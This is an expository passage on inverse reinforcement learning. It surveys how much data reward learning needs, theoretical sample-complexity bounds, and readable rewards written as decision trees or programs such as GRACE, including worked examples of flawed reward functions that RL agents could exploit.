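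A demonstrator may also improve while being recorded. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) give the example of someone who tries films of many genres before discovering a preference for thrillers. They assume only that this person's average loss from not choosing the best option shrinks toward zero. Learning theorists call such a person a *no-regret learner*.

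An observer can then find the best option simply by predicting that the learner most wants whatever they chose last. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the observer's total loss is at most 1 more than the limit on the learner's total loss. But no method can guarantee recovering the whole reward. Once the viewer has settled on thrillers, their behaviour may never show whether they prefer comedies to westerns. The inferred reward is good enough to recommend the next film, but if the thrillers are removed from the catalogue, it may recommend the wrong genre.

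Abdel Sadek and colleagues get a stronger result for a viewer who keeps making mistakes in a regular pattern. If the viewer's choices approach the Boltzmann model over time, the observer can recover the size of every preference from how often the viewer picks each genre. The observer must know β and fix the sum of the rewards in advance. If the viewer's mistakes follow some other pattern, the observer will interpret them as preferences.

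## How much data inverse reinforcement learning needs

In the GRACE paper, Sapora and colleagues write that IRL methods "often require substantial amounts of data". In IRL, data can mean at least three things, and a method may need very little of one and a great deal of another:

- *Demonstrations* are recordings of the expert, and they usually cost a skilled person's time.
- *Non-expert examples* show behaviour that the reward should score lower. They can come from a random policy, from weaker demonstrators or from the learner's own attempts.
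- *Environment interaction* is the number of steps the learner takes in a simulator or in the real world. In a simulator it costs computing time, and on a robot it costs wear, supervision and the occasional broken plate.

The categories overlap. In GAIL, each step the learner takes counts as interaction and also gives the discriminator a non-expert example.

### Demonstrations and practice in GAIL

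Ho and Ermon varied the number of demonstrations on each of their nine control tasks. They cut the expert's behaviour into trajectories of about 50 state-action pairs and gave the learner between 1 and 25 of them, or between 80 and 240 for the humanoid. They compared GAIL with *behavioural cloning*, which trains a network to predict the expert's action in each recorded state and needs no interaction at all. The table shows some of the average returns:

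| Task | Demonstrations | Random policy | Behavioural cloning | GAIL | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 4 | −282 | −494 | 4,516 | 4,463 |
| HalfCheetah | 25 | −282 | 3,719 | 4,840 | 4,463 |
| Ant | 4 | −70 | 1,612 | 3,187 | 4,228 |
| Humanoid | 80 | 123 | 1,397 | 10,201 | 9,575 |
| Reacher | 4 | −43.2 | −11.0 | −67.2 | −4.1 |
| Reacher | 18 | −43.2 | −4.8 | −8.3 | −4.1 |

On the five walking and running robots, GAIL scored at least 0.7 at almost every dataset size, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the expert scores 1. Behavioural cloning needs more demonstrations because its errors compound. A small mistake takes the robot to a state the expert never visited, where the network has no demonstration to copy and makes a larger mistake. GAIL's learner makes such mistakes during training, and the discriminator penalises them.

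Reacher, the simulated arm, was the exception. With four demonstrations, GAIL did worse than a random policy, while behavioural cloning came fairly close to the expert.

GAIL needed far more interaction with the environment than demonstration data. Four HalfCheetah demonstrations contain about 200 state-action pairs, but training took 500 rounds of 50,000 pairs, 25 million in all. For a robot that takes 20 actions a second, that is ten seconds of demonstrations and two weeks of non-stop practice. The humanoid needed 75 million pairs. Ho and Ermon call GAIL "quite sample efficient in terms of expert data" but say that it is not particularly efficient in interaction. It needed about as much interaction as their reinforcement learning algorithm had needed to train the experts on the true cost function, so the demonstrations replaced a hand-written cost function but saved little or no practice.

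These experts were trained networks, which probably behave more consistently than people do, so more demonstrations may be needed when they come from humans. The experiment also measures only the policy, so it can't show how many demonstrations it would take to learn a reward.

### The evidence behind the charge

The GRACE paper cites *EvIL* for the claim that IRL needs a lot of data. But Sapora and colleagues say in *EvIL* that their work is about interaction efficiency, not sample efficiency, which they define as the number of expert demonstrations required. They gave every learner 100 demonstrations, so their experiments can't show how the reward depends on the number of demonstrations.

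The changes that improved retraining in these experiments added no demonstrations, which suggests that a shortage of demonstrations wasn't the problem. The most effective change, random resets, supplied more non-expert examples.

The GRACE paper's own results are better evidence about how many demonstrations are needed, since GAIL scored lower with 10 demonstrations than with 200 on all four simulated robots. This is hard to reconcile with Ho and Ermon's success with four demonstrations, although the two papers used different experts and training set-ups.

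GRACE needs few expert demonstrations but can also use many non-expert examples. On AndroidControl, a set of phone tasks, Sapora and colleagues used 8 to 12 expert trajectories and about 800 negative, non-expert ones. On BabyAI, a set of small maze tasks, they used 8 of each per task. Counting only demonstrations would therefore leave out most of the AndroidControl data.

The claim that inverse reinforcement learning needs a lot of data is therefore well supported for interaction with the environment. The claim is weak for demonstrations if the aim is to imitate the expert, but recovering a reward is a harder problem.

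### Why a reward takes more data than a policy

*How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2024) gives the example of someone choosing between a muffin, a cake and a bad vegetable soup. She slightly prefers the muffin to the cake and hates the soup, so she always eats the muffin. An observer can learn to imitate her after watching one meal, but couldn't learn that she hates the soup from any number of meals.

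The table gives her true reward and three candidates. The last column shows how far the muffin falls short of the best option under each reward, which is all that her behaviour can test:

| Reward | Muffin | Cake | Soup | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 1 | 0.99 | −1 | 0 |
| Cake slightly ahead of muffin | 0.99 | 1 | −1 | 0.01 |
| Soup slightly ahead of muffin | 0.99 | −1 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Soup far ahead of muffin | −1 | −1 | 1 | 2 |

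Her behaviour is strong evidence against the last reward, but it can't distinguish between the middle two. An agent trained on either of those would produce a bad result for her only if it served the soup, and an agent trained on the reward in the third row would serve it.

In a larger problem, this question arises at every state. An imitator needs to know what the expert does only in the states the imitator will reach, but using the reward under new conditions also requires information about states the expert seldom reaches.

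Lazzati and colleagues prove that recovering the full set of rewards that explain an expert's behavior requires a number of expert samples that grows at least in proportion to the number of states, whatever the method. This holds even if the learner can observe the expert's action in any state it chooses, and even if the rewards and dynamics are linear in known features. The result also applies to every broader class of problems that includes the linear ones, so allowing neural rewards doesn't remove the difficulty.

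### What the bounds count

Theorists state such results as *sample complexity*, the number of samples needed for the error to be at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. These results also involve the number of states S, the number of actions A and the number of steps per episode H.

Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study the set of all rewards, with values between −1 and 1, that explain the expert. They count an estimate of this set as accurate if every reward in the true set is within ε of one in the estimated set, and the other way round. When the dynamics stay the same throughout an episode, they prove that some problems require an average of at least

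(1/512) · (H²SA/ε²) · (½ log(1/δ) + S/5)

samples. Take a grid of 100 cells with four moves and episodes of 20 steps, and suppose we accept an error of 0.1 and a 1 in 32 chance of failure. Then H²SA/ε² is 16 million, the last bracket is about 21.7, and the bound is about 680,000 samples. If the dynamics may differ from step to step, a similar formula gives 6.8 million.

The bound applies to a learner that already knows the expert's policy exactly, so none of these samples is a demonstration. For each sample, the learner picks a state and an action and sees which state follows. It needs this information because whether a reward explains the expert's behavior depends on where the actions the expert didn't take would have led.

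In one of the problems used in the proof, every action leads to a good state or a bad state with equal probability, except for one that leads to the good state slightly more often, and the expert doesn't take it. A reward that favours the good state can explain the expert's choice only if it also penalises that action, so the learner has to identify that action. This is like looking for one slightly biased coin among fair ones. Detecting a bias half as large takes about four times as many tosses, which is why halving ε quadruples the bound.

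Metelli and colleagues also analyse a simple method that samples every combination of state, action and step equally often. The upper bound on the number of samples it needs grows like the lower bound, apart from logarithmic factors. But for the grid above, the upper bound is about 150 billion samples, more than 200,000 times the lower bound. These formulas show how the number of samples needed grows with the size of a problem, but they are of little use for planning an experiment.

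Restricting the reward to states, as AIRL does to remove shaping, can make the reward harder to estimate. Suppose a driver always turns left, which leads to a dry road 50.1% of the time and an icy one otherwise, while turning right leads to a dry road 50% of the time. If the reward depends only on the road, a dry road must be worth at least as much as an icy one. A learner that estimates the left turn's probability at 49.9% would conclude the opposite. Metelli and colleagues use a similar example to show that a tiny error in the dynamics can greatly change the set of state-only rewards that fit the behavior. Because the gap between the two probabilities can be arbitrarily small, no fixed number of samples is enough for every such problem.

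### Learning from recordings alone

A learner usually can't choose which states to sample. Zhao, Wang and Bai (2023), in *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?*, prove guarantees for learning from recordings alone. If the recordings are complete expert trajectories, the number needed grows at most as H³S²/ε². They describe IRL from recordings as "no harder than standard RL", apart from a factor that can be as large as S.

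However, this guarantee measures the error only in states the expert visits, weighted by how often it visits them. For any other policy, such as one trained on the learned reward in a new setting, the amount of data needed also grows with a *concentrability coefficient*, which compares how often the policy visits each state-action pair with how often that pair appears in the recordings. If an agent will spend 10% of its time on a road that takes up 0.1% of the recordings, that road contributes a ratio of 100. If the recordings never include the road, the ratio is infinite and there is no guarantee.

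Zhao and colleagues' algorithm also lowers its reward estimate where recorded data is sparse, by enough that the estimate is very unlikely to exceed the true reward. This gives an agent trained on the estimate less incentive to visit states missing from the recordings, a safeguard that GAIL's discriminator lacks.

Published bounds disagree partly because the papers define success differently. *Provably Efficient Learning of Transferable Rewards* (Metelli, Ramponi and colleagues, 2021) and a later paper on active exploration by Lindner, Krause and Ramponi derive sample requirements that grow only in proportion to S. Both measure the error for one reference reward instead of the worst reward in the set, which is an easier target. Zhao and colleagues also show that an estimate can count as perfect under Lindner and colleagues' measure even when its set of rewards is far from the true one.

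Lazzati and colleagues choose a different target so that the amount of data needed no longer depends on the number of states. Their algorithm takes a candidate reward and estimates the shortfall described in the muffin example. It uses the demonstrations only to estimate the expert's return under that reward, and explores the environment to estimate the best possible return. If the reward is a weighted sum of d known features, the number of demonstrations needed grows with d. For a reward like the Pittsburgh taxi model's, d is 22, while the number of states is more than 300,000. The drawback is that the algorithm can't distinguish between the two middle rows of the muffin table.

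The table leaves out constants and logarithmic factors. Its last row comes from the method for choosing environments that Villin and colleagues proposed:

| Result | Target | What it counts | Growth | Covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metelli and colleagues | All rewards that explain the expert | Samples of the dynamics | H³S²A/ε² | Tables |
| Zhao and colleagues | The same, where the expert goes | Demonstrations | H³S²/ε² | Tables |
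| Zhao and colleagues | The same, for every policy | Episodes of exploration with expert feedback | H⁴S²A/ε² | Tables |
| Lazzati and colleagues | The shortfall of a given reward | Demonstrations | H³d/ε² | Linear features |
| Lazzati and colleagues | The shortfall of a given reward | Episodes of exploration | H⁵d²/ε² | Linear features |
| Villin and colleagues | A policy that performs well in every available environment | Demonstrations after a warm-up | d²/ε if the dynamics are deterministic | Linear features |

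None of these guarantees covers a neural reward that learns its own features. *Reward Compatibility* (2025) lists upper and lower bounds by Komanduru and Honorio, but these are also for the tabular case. Lazzati and colleagues leave more general functions to future work, while Villin and colleagues suggest treating a network's last hidden layer as the features. That would give a value for d, but the guarantee assumes the features are known in advance, and a network has to learn them from the same data.

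### Needing fewer demonstrations

Villin and colleagues reduce the number of demonstrations needed by choosing where the expert gives them. In one experiment, they generated sets of 100 mazes that shared three goals of different values but had different walls. A learner that chose its mazes did as well after 20 demonstrations as one that cycled through them did after 100. Some of the mazes it chose most often had no route to any goal. These mazes were useful because an expert that moves at random in an open maze shows that the squares it can reach are all worth the same.

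The data saved by actively choosing environments depends on how much the environments differ. Choosing among them made no difference when they all revealed the same information about the reward. In a test where the environments differed unevenly, Villin and colleagues gave each method 100 demonstrations and evaluated the result in 1,000 new environments. The largest loss of return was 0.126 for active choice, 0.196 for cycling through the environments and 0.244 for a learner trained in only one. For GAIL, also trained in only one, the largest loss was 0.961.

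Their guarantee improves faster with more data than the others in the table, with only about twice as many demonstrations needed to halve the error. They assume that the expert and learner both follow the maximum-entropy model, in which choices vary smoothly with the reward. A small error in the reward then causes a loss proportional to the square of that error, so halving the reward error cuts the loss to a quarter. The guarantee applies only after the warm-up cycle through the environments, but in the mazes the learner did better without the warm-up.

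This method needs fewer demonstrations but more computation, because the learner has to find an optimal policy for every environment it has used each time it updates the reward. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also count only demonstrations in their guarantee for learning from several experts. They assume that a reinforcement learning algorithm is available as a subroutine and do not count its interactions with the environment. This is sensible when simulated interactions are much easier to get than expert demonstrations, but a method with low sample complexity can still need a very large number of interactions.

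If the learner knows roughly how good weaker demonstrators are, their behaviour can also rule out some rewards that fit the best expert. But *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (2024) proves that estimating this narrower set of rewards requires more data than learning from one expert.

### Needing less interaction

Ho and Ermon expected GAIL to learn much faster if its starting policy came from behavioural cloning, which needs no interaction with the environment. They also pointed to guided cost learning, the method behind the almond-pouring robot, which needs less interaction because it fits a model of the dynamics as it learns. That method works only where simple linear models, refitted for each moment of the task, describe the motion well. They thought the method needing the least data would combine a good model of the environment with asking the expert which action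 to take.

Much of the interaction goes into exploration. With two actions per step, a 20-step task has about a million possible action sequences, and each further step doubles the number. The interaction that reinforcement learning needs can grow exponentially in the same way. According to Sapora and colleagues in *EvIL*, in 2023 Swamy and colleagues found the first general IRL algorithm that avoids this, needing interaction that grows only polynomially with the length of the task. A year earlier, Swamy and colleagues had published an algorithm that needs as few demonstrations as possible in the worst case.

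These methods reduce the interaction needed to find a policy while the reward is being learned, but training a new policy on the finished reward takes further interaction. *EvIL* searches for a shaping term that can reduce this further interaction if the search runs in a simulator. The shaping term it found still made retraining faster after the robot's body was changed.

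## Rewards written as decision trees or code

A surrogate tree only approximates the function that the agent optimises, as does a set of trajectory pairs like the ones Wehner and colleagues generated. If the reward is instead learned as a tree or a program, a person can read the same function the agent trains on.

In this section, a reward is *readable by construction* if a person can work out any of its values from the written rule, in a few steps, using only inputs whose meaning they know. The Pittsburgh taxi weights meet this definition. So does the table of rewards that AIRL learned on Jenner and Gleave's grid, since anyone can look up the number for a given square and move. Yet the table as a whole made no sense. Working out one value is easier than understanding the whole reward, and the difference grows as the rule or table gets larger.

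### Big trees, long programs and the world's roads

A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether an aircraft's altitude is below 50, and assigns a reward at the end of each path, called a *leaf*. A balanced tree with 512 leaves needs only nine tests to produce any reward, but a person has to read 512 rules to know the reward in every case. If every test compares one input with a threshold, a short script can check all the leaves to find whether the reward is ever positive below an altitude of 50. Testing a neural network one state at a time can't settle such a question.

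The length of a reward program is a poor guide to how easy it is to interpret. GRACE, which generates rewards as Python code, produced a reward of about 220 lines for setting a timer on an Android phone. Most of the lines find the digits on the screen, and someone who knows Python can follow them. Its reward for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, has fewer than 40 lines but is harder to interpret because the inputs are called `state[0]`, `state[1]` and so on, with no indication of what they measure.

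The Google Maps reward, with its 360 million parameters, looks like an extreme case of an unreadable network. But as *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) explains, the neural network has only 144,000 of them. Nearly all the rest are individual weights, one for each permitted move from one road segment to the next, and a penalty during training pushes them toward zero. The researchers compared several forms of reward in nine cities, using the same learning algorithm, and counted how often the best route under each reward exactly matched the driver's:

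| Form of reward | Parameters in the worldwide version | Exact matches, driving |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum of road features | 3,900 | 45.5% |
| Neural network | 144,000 | 46.3% |
| One weight per move | 360 million | 49.3% |
| Network plus one weight per move | 360 million | 50.3% |

Most of the improvement came from the individual weights. But when used alone, they gave the drivers' actual routes a far lower probability than any other form did, and adding the network fixed this.

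A person can look up any one of these weights. In Nottingham, the map data marked a good route as private property because of a gate that is never closed, so the usual penalties favoured a long, narrow detour. The learned weights included a large positive correction on the gated segment. This correction is easy to spot on a map, but someone has to check the location to find its cause, because drivers who liked the view could have produced the same number.

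The network's contribution ends up in the same form. Google can compute the reward for every move in advance and store the results in a database, which lets it plan routes quickly. A person could therefore look up the reward for any one turn, as with AIRL's table, but nobody could read all of them. The individual weights also don't cover roads that open after training.

### Trees learned from preferences

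The tree rewards in this section learn from *preferences*, judgements about which of two recorded trajectories is better, and not directly from demonstrations. Bewley and Lecue (2021), in *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions*, used 600 to 620 judgements per task, which take a person about an hour. Their method has four steps:

1. Give each trajectory a score that fits the judgements, so that trajectories people usually prefer get high scores.
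2. Divide each score equally among the trajectory's steps.
3. Grow the tree one question at a time, choosing questions that separate high-scoring steps from low-scoring ones. Each leaf's reward is the average score of the steps that fall in it.
4. Prune the tree to the size that best balances accuracy on the judgements against the number of leaves.

Suppose a good trajectory scores 20, a bad one scores 0, and each lasts 10 steps. Each step of the good trajectory then counts as 2 and each step of the bad one as 0. A leaf with six steps from the good trajectory and two from the bad one gets a reward of 1.5, the average over its eight steps. The reward reflects how many of the leaf's steps come from the good trajectory, whether or not those steps caused its high score.

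Bewley and Lecue tested the method on four simulated tasks. With synthetic judgements computed from the true reward, agents trained on the trees did as well as agents trained on the true reward in two tasks and slightly worse in the other two. With judgements from 62 people, the trees worked for balancing a pendulum and landing a spacecraft, but failed for a maze and for RoboCar, in which a car has to reach a goal. The RoboCar tree contained these rules:

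- Within 1.16 of the goal, the reward is at its highest.
- Within 5.84 of the goal, there is a smaller positive reward.
- Farther away, there is a penalty for leaving a narrow corridor around the car's starting line.
- Farther away but inside the corridor, there is a reward for facing away from the goal.

The last two rules are wrong, and Bewley and Lecue could trace them to the data. The car always started facing right, so it reached goals on the right most easily, and most of the successful recordings showed it driving straight ahead. Agents trained on this tree sometimes drove straight ahead even when the goal was behind them. This is the same problem as in the brake-light example, and the tree form made it easy to find but didn't prevent it.

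Reading the trees also helped explain a failure with the spacecraft. In a separate experiment, one person gave feedback while the agent was learning. When all the judgements came early in training, the tree rewarded being close to the ground at any speed, and the agent crashed. When the person spread the same number of judgements over more of the training, the tree penalised falling faster than 0.55, and the landings became softer. None of the trees learned from people's judgements tested the action, so their rewards depended only on the state. AIRL also needs a reward that depends only on the state to separate the reward from the shaping.

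In *Reward Learning with Trees*, Bewley, Lawry and colleagues (2022) moved to harder tasks in which one simulated aircraft has to follow, chase or land beside another. They grew each tree by choosing the questions that most reduced the number of wrongly predicted preferences. With 1,000 synthetic judgements per task, the trees had about 20 leaves. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and an agent given the true reward scores 100, agents trained on the trees typically scored 88, 96 and 95 on the three tasks, while agents trained on neural rewards scored almost 100.

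The largest loss was on the following task, where the true reward is a simple linear function. A tree can only approximate a linear function with a series of flat steps, so a weighted sum would have been shorter and more accurate. Bewley and colleagues suggest that the gap between trees and networks narrows as the true reward becomes more complex, but say this needs more testing.

Bewley and colleagues then read one 17-leaf tree for the chasing task. Its rules included the exact altitude limit of 50, and agents trained on it broke the limit in only 8 of 500 flights. The rules missed the ideal distance from the other aircraft, which was 20, because the smallest distance in any of them was 43.3. One leaf gave a high reward for being more than 73 away, based on a single step of one good flight. The rewards are averages, so the researchers could trace each one back to the flights and judgements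 behind it. For example, the low reward for flying below 50 came from 30 steps in four flights.

This is hard to do with a network. But they recognised 43.3 as a mistake because they knew the true distance was 20. A reader who didn't know the true reward would need some knowledge of flying to see that the tree had the wrong distance.

### Trees with small networks inside

Asking about one input at a time doesn't work for images, since no single pixel means anything. Kalra and Brown (2023), in *Can Differentiable Decision Trees Enable Interpretable Reward Learning from Human Feedback?*, replaced each yes-or-no question with a probability of going left,

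p(x) = σ(β(x·w + b)),

where x is the input, w and b are learned, and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. A large β makes the answer close to a firm yes or no. The tree's reward is the sum of all the leaves' values, each weighted by the probability of reaching that leaf. Ordinary network training can then adjust the whole tree at once. Their tree also learns from preferences, though they note that other researchers have expressed demonstrations as preferences too.

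Their clearest example is CartPole, in which a cart moves along a track to keep a pole upright. The true reward was 1 when the pole was within 12° of vertical and the cart within 2.4 units of the centre, and 0 otherwise. They trained a tree with three questions and four leaves on recordings of random behaviour, in which the pole usually falls long before the cart reaches the end of the track. Heatmaps of the three questions showed that the tree had learned the rule about the pole but no clear limit on the cart's position. A policy trained on this reward still did well from the usual starting position, so watching the policy would not have revealed the missing limit.

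For images, each question in the tree uses a small convolutional network. Kalra and Brown explain each question by sorting example images from the most to the least likely to take the left branch. Someone then has to guess what the images at each end have in common, much as people do when interpreting the features of a sparse autoencoder. The tree shows how the answers combine, but not how each network computes its answer.

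A finished tree can give either a soft or a hard reward. The soft reward is the average of the leaf values, weighted by the chance of reaching each leaf. If a state has a 60% chance of reaching a leaf worth 1 and a 40% chance of reaching a leaf worth 0, its soft reward is 0.6. The hard reward is the value of the most likely leaf, which is 1 in this case. The hard reward is easier to trace, but the soft one changes gradually and gives a learning agent more guidance. If the agent trains on the soft reward and a person reads the hard one, the person is again reading an approximation of the reward the agent was trained on.

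### How GRACE writes a reward

GRACE learns from demonstrations, as GAIL and AIRL do. Code has no gradient to follow, so Sapora and colleagues improve it by an evolutionary search:

1. Show the language model some expert trajectories, and ask for reward programs that give high values to expert states and low values to all others.
2. Score every program on expert states and on negative examples, which usually come from a random policy at first.
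3. Pick a program, favouring those with high scores. Show the language model its code and some of the states it misjudged, with the values it gave them, and ask for a corrected version.
4. Keep the best 20 programs, and repeat steps 2 and 3 for up to 100 generations.
5. Train a policy on the best program for a limited time, add the policy's trajectories to the negative examples, and return to step 2.

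If the policy still learns badly, the method also gives the language model complete expert trajectories, with the reward at each step, and has it rewrite the program so that the reward rises steadily along them. The whole search took about 2,000 calls to the language model for each robot task.

The score in step 2 uses AIRL's discriminator D, with the program's output in place of the network's f:

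score = average of log D over expert states + average of log(1 − D) over negative states

Suppose the policy gives every action a probability of ½. A program that assigns a reward of 3 to expert states and −3 to negative states scores −0.12, so the search ranks it above a program that returns 0 for every state, which scores −1.50.

Sapora and colleagues chose this score so that the rewards would transfer to new conditions, but AIRL's argument for transfer requires a learner that improves until it matches the expert. On the maze and phone tasks they skipped step 5, so the negative examples never improved, and a program could reach a high score just by distinguishing an expert from a very bad player.

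When GRACE does use step 5, it keeps the old negative examples and scores every new program on all of them. This is an advantage over GAIL's training loop, in which the discriminator can stop penalizing falls once the learner stops falling. A GRACE program with the same fault would get a lower score because the earlier falls are still among the examples.

### Reading a reward program

The following function is a simplified version of the programs GRACE generated for the BabyAI mazes. The task is to go to a ball of a given colour, and it ends when the agent stands next to the ball and faces it.

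```python
def reward(grid, colour):
    agent = find(grid, "agent")
    ball = find(grid, "ball", colour)
    if ball is None:
        return 0.0
    distance = abs(agent.row - ball.row) + abs(agent.col - ball.col)
    if distance == 1:
        return 100.0
    return 1.0 / (1.0 + distance)
```

A reader can see from the code that, if `find` works, the reward depends only on the positions of the agent and the ball, and not on walls, other objects or the time. A saliency map couldn't establish this for a neural network.

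The test `distance == 1` is a mistake because it gives the agent 100 for every step beside the ball, whichever way it faces, but the task ends only when the agent faces the ball. The agent therefore maximizes its reward by standing beside the ball and facing away. One of GRACE's earlier programs had a rule like this, and a later version gave the 100 only if the target was directly in front of the agent.

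The corrected reward has a subtler problem that can make it optimal to delay finishing the task. An agent beside the ball but facing away now receives 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5 per step, and turning to face the ball gives it 100 and ends the task. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, waiting one step is worth 0.5 + 99 = 99.5, so finishing immediately is better. With γ at 0.999, waiting is worth 0.5 + 99.9 = 100.4, so the optimal agent delays finishing until just before time runs out. GRACE's later program gives the same bonus, and Sapora and colleagues trained their BabyAI agents with γ at 0.999. The agents' success rates wouldn't show such a delay, and a trained agent might never discover that waiting increases its return. Nobody could find this problem from the code alone, because the code doesn't include γ.

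The timer program has a fault that is easier to find. If it finds no number in the instruction, it defaults to one minute, so for "set a timer for half an hour" it would reward the agent for setting a one-minute timer. A few recorded demonstrations might never include such an instruction, but someone who reads the function can spot the default.

Comments in generated code can mislead the reader. In the Hopper program, one line is commented as a "strong bonus" for negative values of `state[0]`, but it adds the negative value to the reward, which lowers it. With all terms included, a value of −1 lowers the reward by 2.5 points and a value of +1 lowers it by 2, which is the reverse of the preference described in the comment.

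### GRACE against GAIL and AIRL

Sapora and colleagues trained policies on GRACE's rewards for 20 BabyAI tasks, using 8 expert trajectories per task, and compared them with GAIL, which had 2,000. They also trained policies on the true reward, which the agent receives only when it succeeds. The table shows some of the success rates:

| Task | True reward | GRACE | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the red ball | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.35 |
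| Open two doors | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.37 |
| Open a door in a given location | 0.39 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| Place an object between two others (new) | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Open the door that matches the key (new) | 0.79 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Sort two balls into two rooms (new) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Several tasks with a single reward | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.31 |

GRACE sometimes beat the true reward because its programs also reward partial progress. Success rates averaged over the 20 separate tasks were 0.71 for GRACE, 0.68 for the true reward and 0.47 for GAIL. The gap between GRACE and GAIL is clear but smaller than in the multi-task result.

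The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of writing the reward as code. GAIL's reward model, a vision-language network with half a billion parameters, had to detect success from images, whereas GRACE's programs took as input a grid of numbers giving the type, colour and state of each cell's contents. A network given the same grid might have needed far fewer than 2,000 trajectories. GRACE's language model had also already learned what a red ball and a locked door are, while its eight trajectories supplied only eight positive examples, because Sapora and colleagues counted only the last state of each as a success.

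The language model may have seen BabyAI's public code during its training. To guard against this, Sapora and colleagues designed the three tasks marked "new". Two of them are of little use for judging GRACE's rewards, because agents rarely or never succeeded even with the true reward. On the third, agents did less than half as well with GRACE's reward as with the true one. There is therefore little evidence that GRACE works on unfamiliar tasks.

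On four simulated robots, GRACE used either GPT-4o or Qwen3-Coder-30B as its language model. The table shows average returns, with 200 expert trajectories for GAIL and AIRL:

| Robot | True reward | GRACE, GPT-4o | GRACE, Qwen3 | GAIL | AIRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,212 | 2,143 | 2,106 | 2,056 | 2,028 |
| Walker | 2,675 | 2,072 | 2,229 | 1,982 | 2,108 |
| Ant | 6,239 | 5,707 | 6,085 | 5,521 | 4,308 |
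| Humanoid | 6,455 | 5,809 | 5,921 | 6,521 | 6,512 |

GRACE did slightly better than the neural methods on Hopper and Ant. On Walker, its results varied by about 600 points between runs, more than the differences between methods. On Humanoid, GAIL and AIRL were clearly better and matched the true reward, which contradicts the paper's claim that GRACE matches or beats the baselines on every task. Sapora and colleagues suspect that the language model couldn't interpret the long lists of numbers describing a humanoid's state. Both language models are old by late 2026 standards, and a newer one might do better.

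### What a perfect score establishes

Sapora and colleagues describe GRACE's rewards as code that people can inspect and verify. They report a perfect score of 1.0 on every BabyAI task and on the phone tasks, and explain that 1.0 means the program gives every expert state a higher value than every negative state. The AIRL formula can't produce a 1.0 because it adds logarithms of probabilities, so its result is never above 0.

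Separation is the weakest standard for a reward, and a reward can meet it yet still train agents poorly. On the door-and-key task, the program reached a perfect score, but agents trained on it succeeded only 35% of the time, compared with 79% for the true reward. Sapora and colleagues don't explain this gap, but they describe similar failures on other tasks. For the task with two doors, GRACE often wrote a reward that ignored the order in which the agent had to open them. A random agent is unlikely to open both doors in the wrong order, so the negative examples may never have included that mistake. For sorting balls, GRACE sometimes wrote a reward for picking up both balls and dropping them anywhere.

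They point out that a relevant negative example easily fixes such errors. Step 5 can supply one automatically if the trained policy happens to make the mistake. Otherwise, someone has to notice the error and supply the example.

Another weakness of the phone tasks is that the expert trajectories came from the Clock app and the negative ones from other apps, so a program could separate them by checking only whether the Clock app was open. The language model could also drop expert states it classified as unnecessary for completing the task. This probably led to better programs, including the timer reward, which checks the digits, but it also means that the score partly measures whether the program matches the language model's own criteria for success.

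Code allows some checks that a score doesn't. A reader can rule out any dependence on the wrong inputs, find a bad default, or work out how an agent could exploit a bonus. The GRACE experiments measured scores and policies, not whether people could find such faults in practice. A reader could fully verify a program only if they already completely understood its intended behaviour, as in the ball task.

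### Rewards that have to see

Sapora and colleagues say that code is a poor fit for images and other large inputs. Their example is the instruction "navigate to the cat". No one can write a useful rule that recognises a cat from pixel values, but a network can learn to recognise one. Code can also break completely when one of its assumptions fails, while networks often degrade more gradually.

*Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) surveys 114 methods in which a large pretrained model helps judge a robot's behaviour, often by comparing video with an instruction such as "put the bowl on the plate". Many of these methods learn from successes and failures on many tasks, not only from expert demonstrations. A single evaluator can then serve thousands of tasks, which is a strong argument for neural rewards in robotics. A hand-written rule for the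 bowl task needs the positions of the bowl, the plate and the gripper, and every other task needs its own rule.

Liang and colleagues tested 27 evaluators on 1,117 videos of real robots. The best ranked complete attempts well enough to be used for selecting or filtering them. Their moment-by-moment scores were less reliable and tended to follow how much of the attempt had elapsed, even when the robot had undone its progress. None gave a warning when the video didn't show whether the task had succeeded. Liang and colleagues also cite an experiment in which training a robot on a learned reward made it succeed more often but handle the wrong object more often.

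Sapora and colleagues suggest letting the reward program call a pretrained object detector, so that the code contains the logic and a neural network recognizes the objects. Part of the reward would still be unreadable, but that part would be easier to test. Anyone can say whether a photograph contains a cat, so researchers can check the detector against labelled photographs, whereas they have no labels for the correct reward.

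### Other readable forms

Several papers from 2026 learn readable rewards from demonstrations without using trees or code. *Reconstructing Fraudulent Strategies in Online Payments via Interpretable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (He, Han and colleagues, 2026) returns to a weighted sum of named features, but adds features that represent combinations of conditions. For example, one feature is 1 if the fraudster switches cards on the same device right after the payment system rejects a payment as risky. This lets a linear reward depend on combinations, but someone has to think of the right ones.

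The demonstrations were real fraudulent payments at Ant International, a payment company. The learned weights led He and colleagues to a pattern of rapid retries with different cards, which matched 3.95% of fraudulent payment histories and 0.25% of legitimate ones. They also used the reward to generate artificial fraud for training detectors, which caught 393 more fraudulent payments in a 30-day trial. Without the combined features, adding artificial fraud made their main detector slightly worse on two of three measures and improved the third by less than half as much as the full method did. These results show that the reward is useful, but they can't show that it matches what the fraudsters wanted, which nobody knows.

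A reward can also be small without being easy to read. In Rusu, Praturu and colleagues' *Hyperbolic Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a state's reward depends on its distance from a learned ideal point:

R(s) = −½ d(φ(s), θ)²

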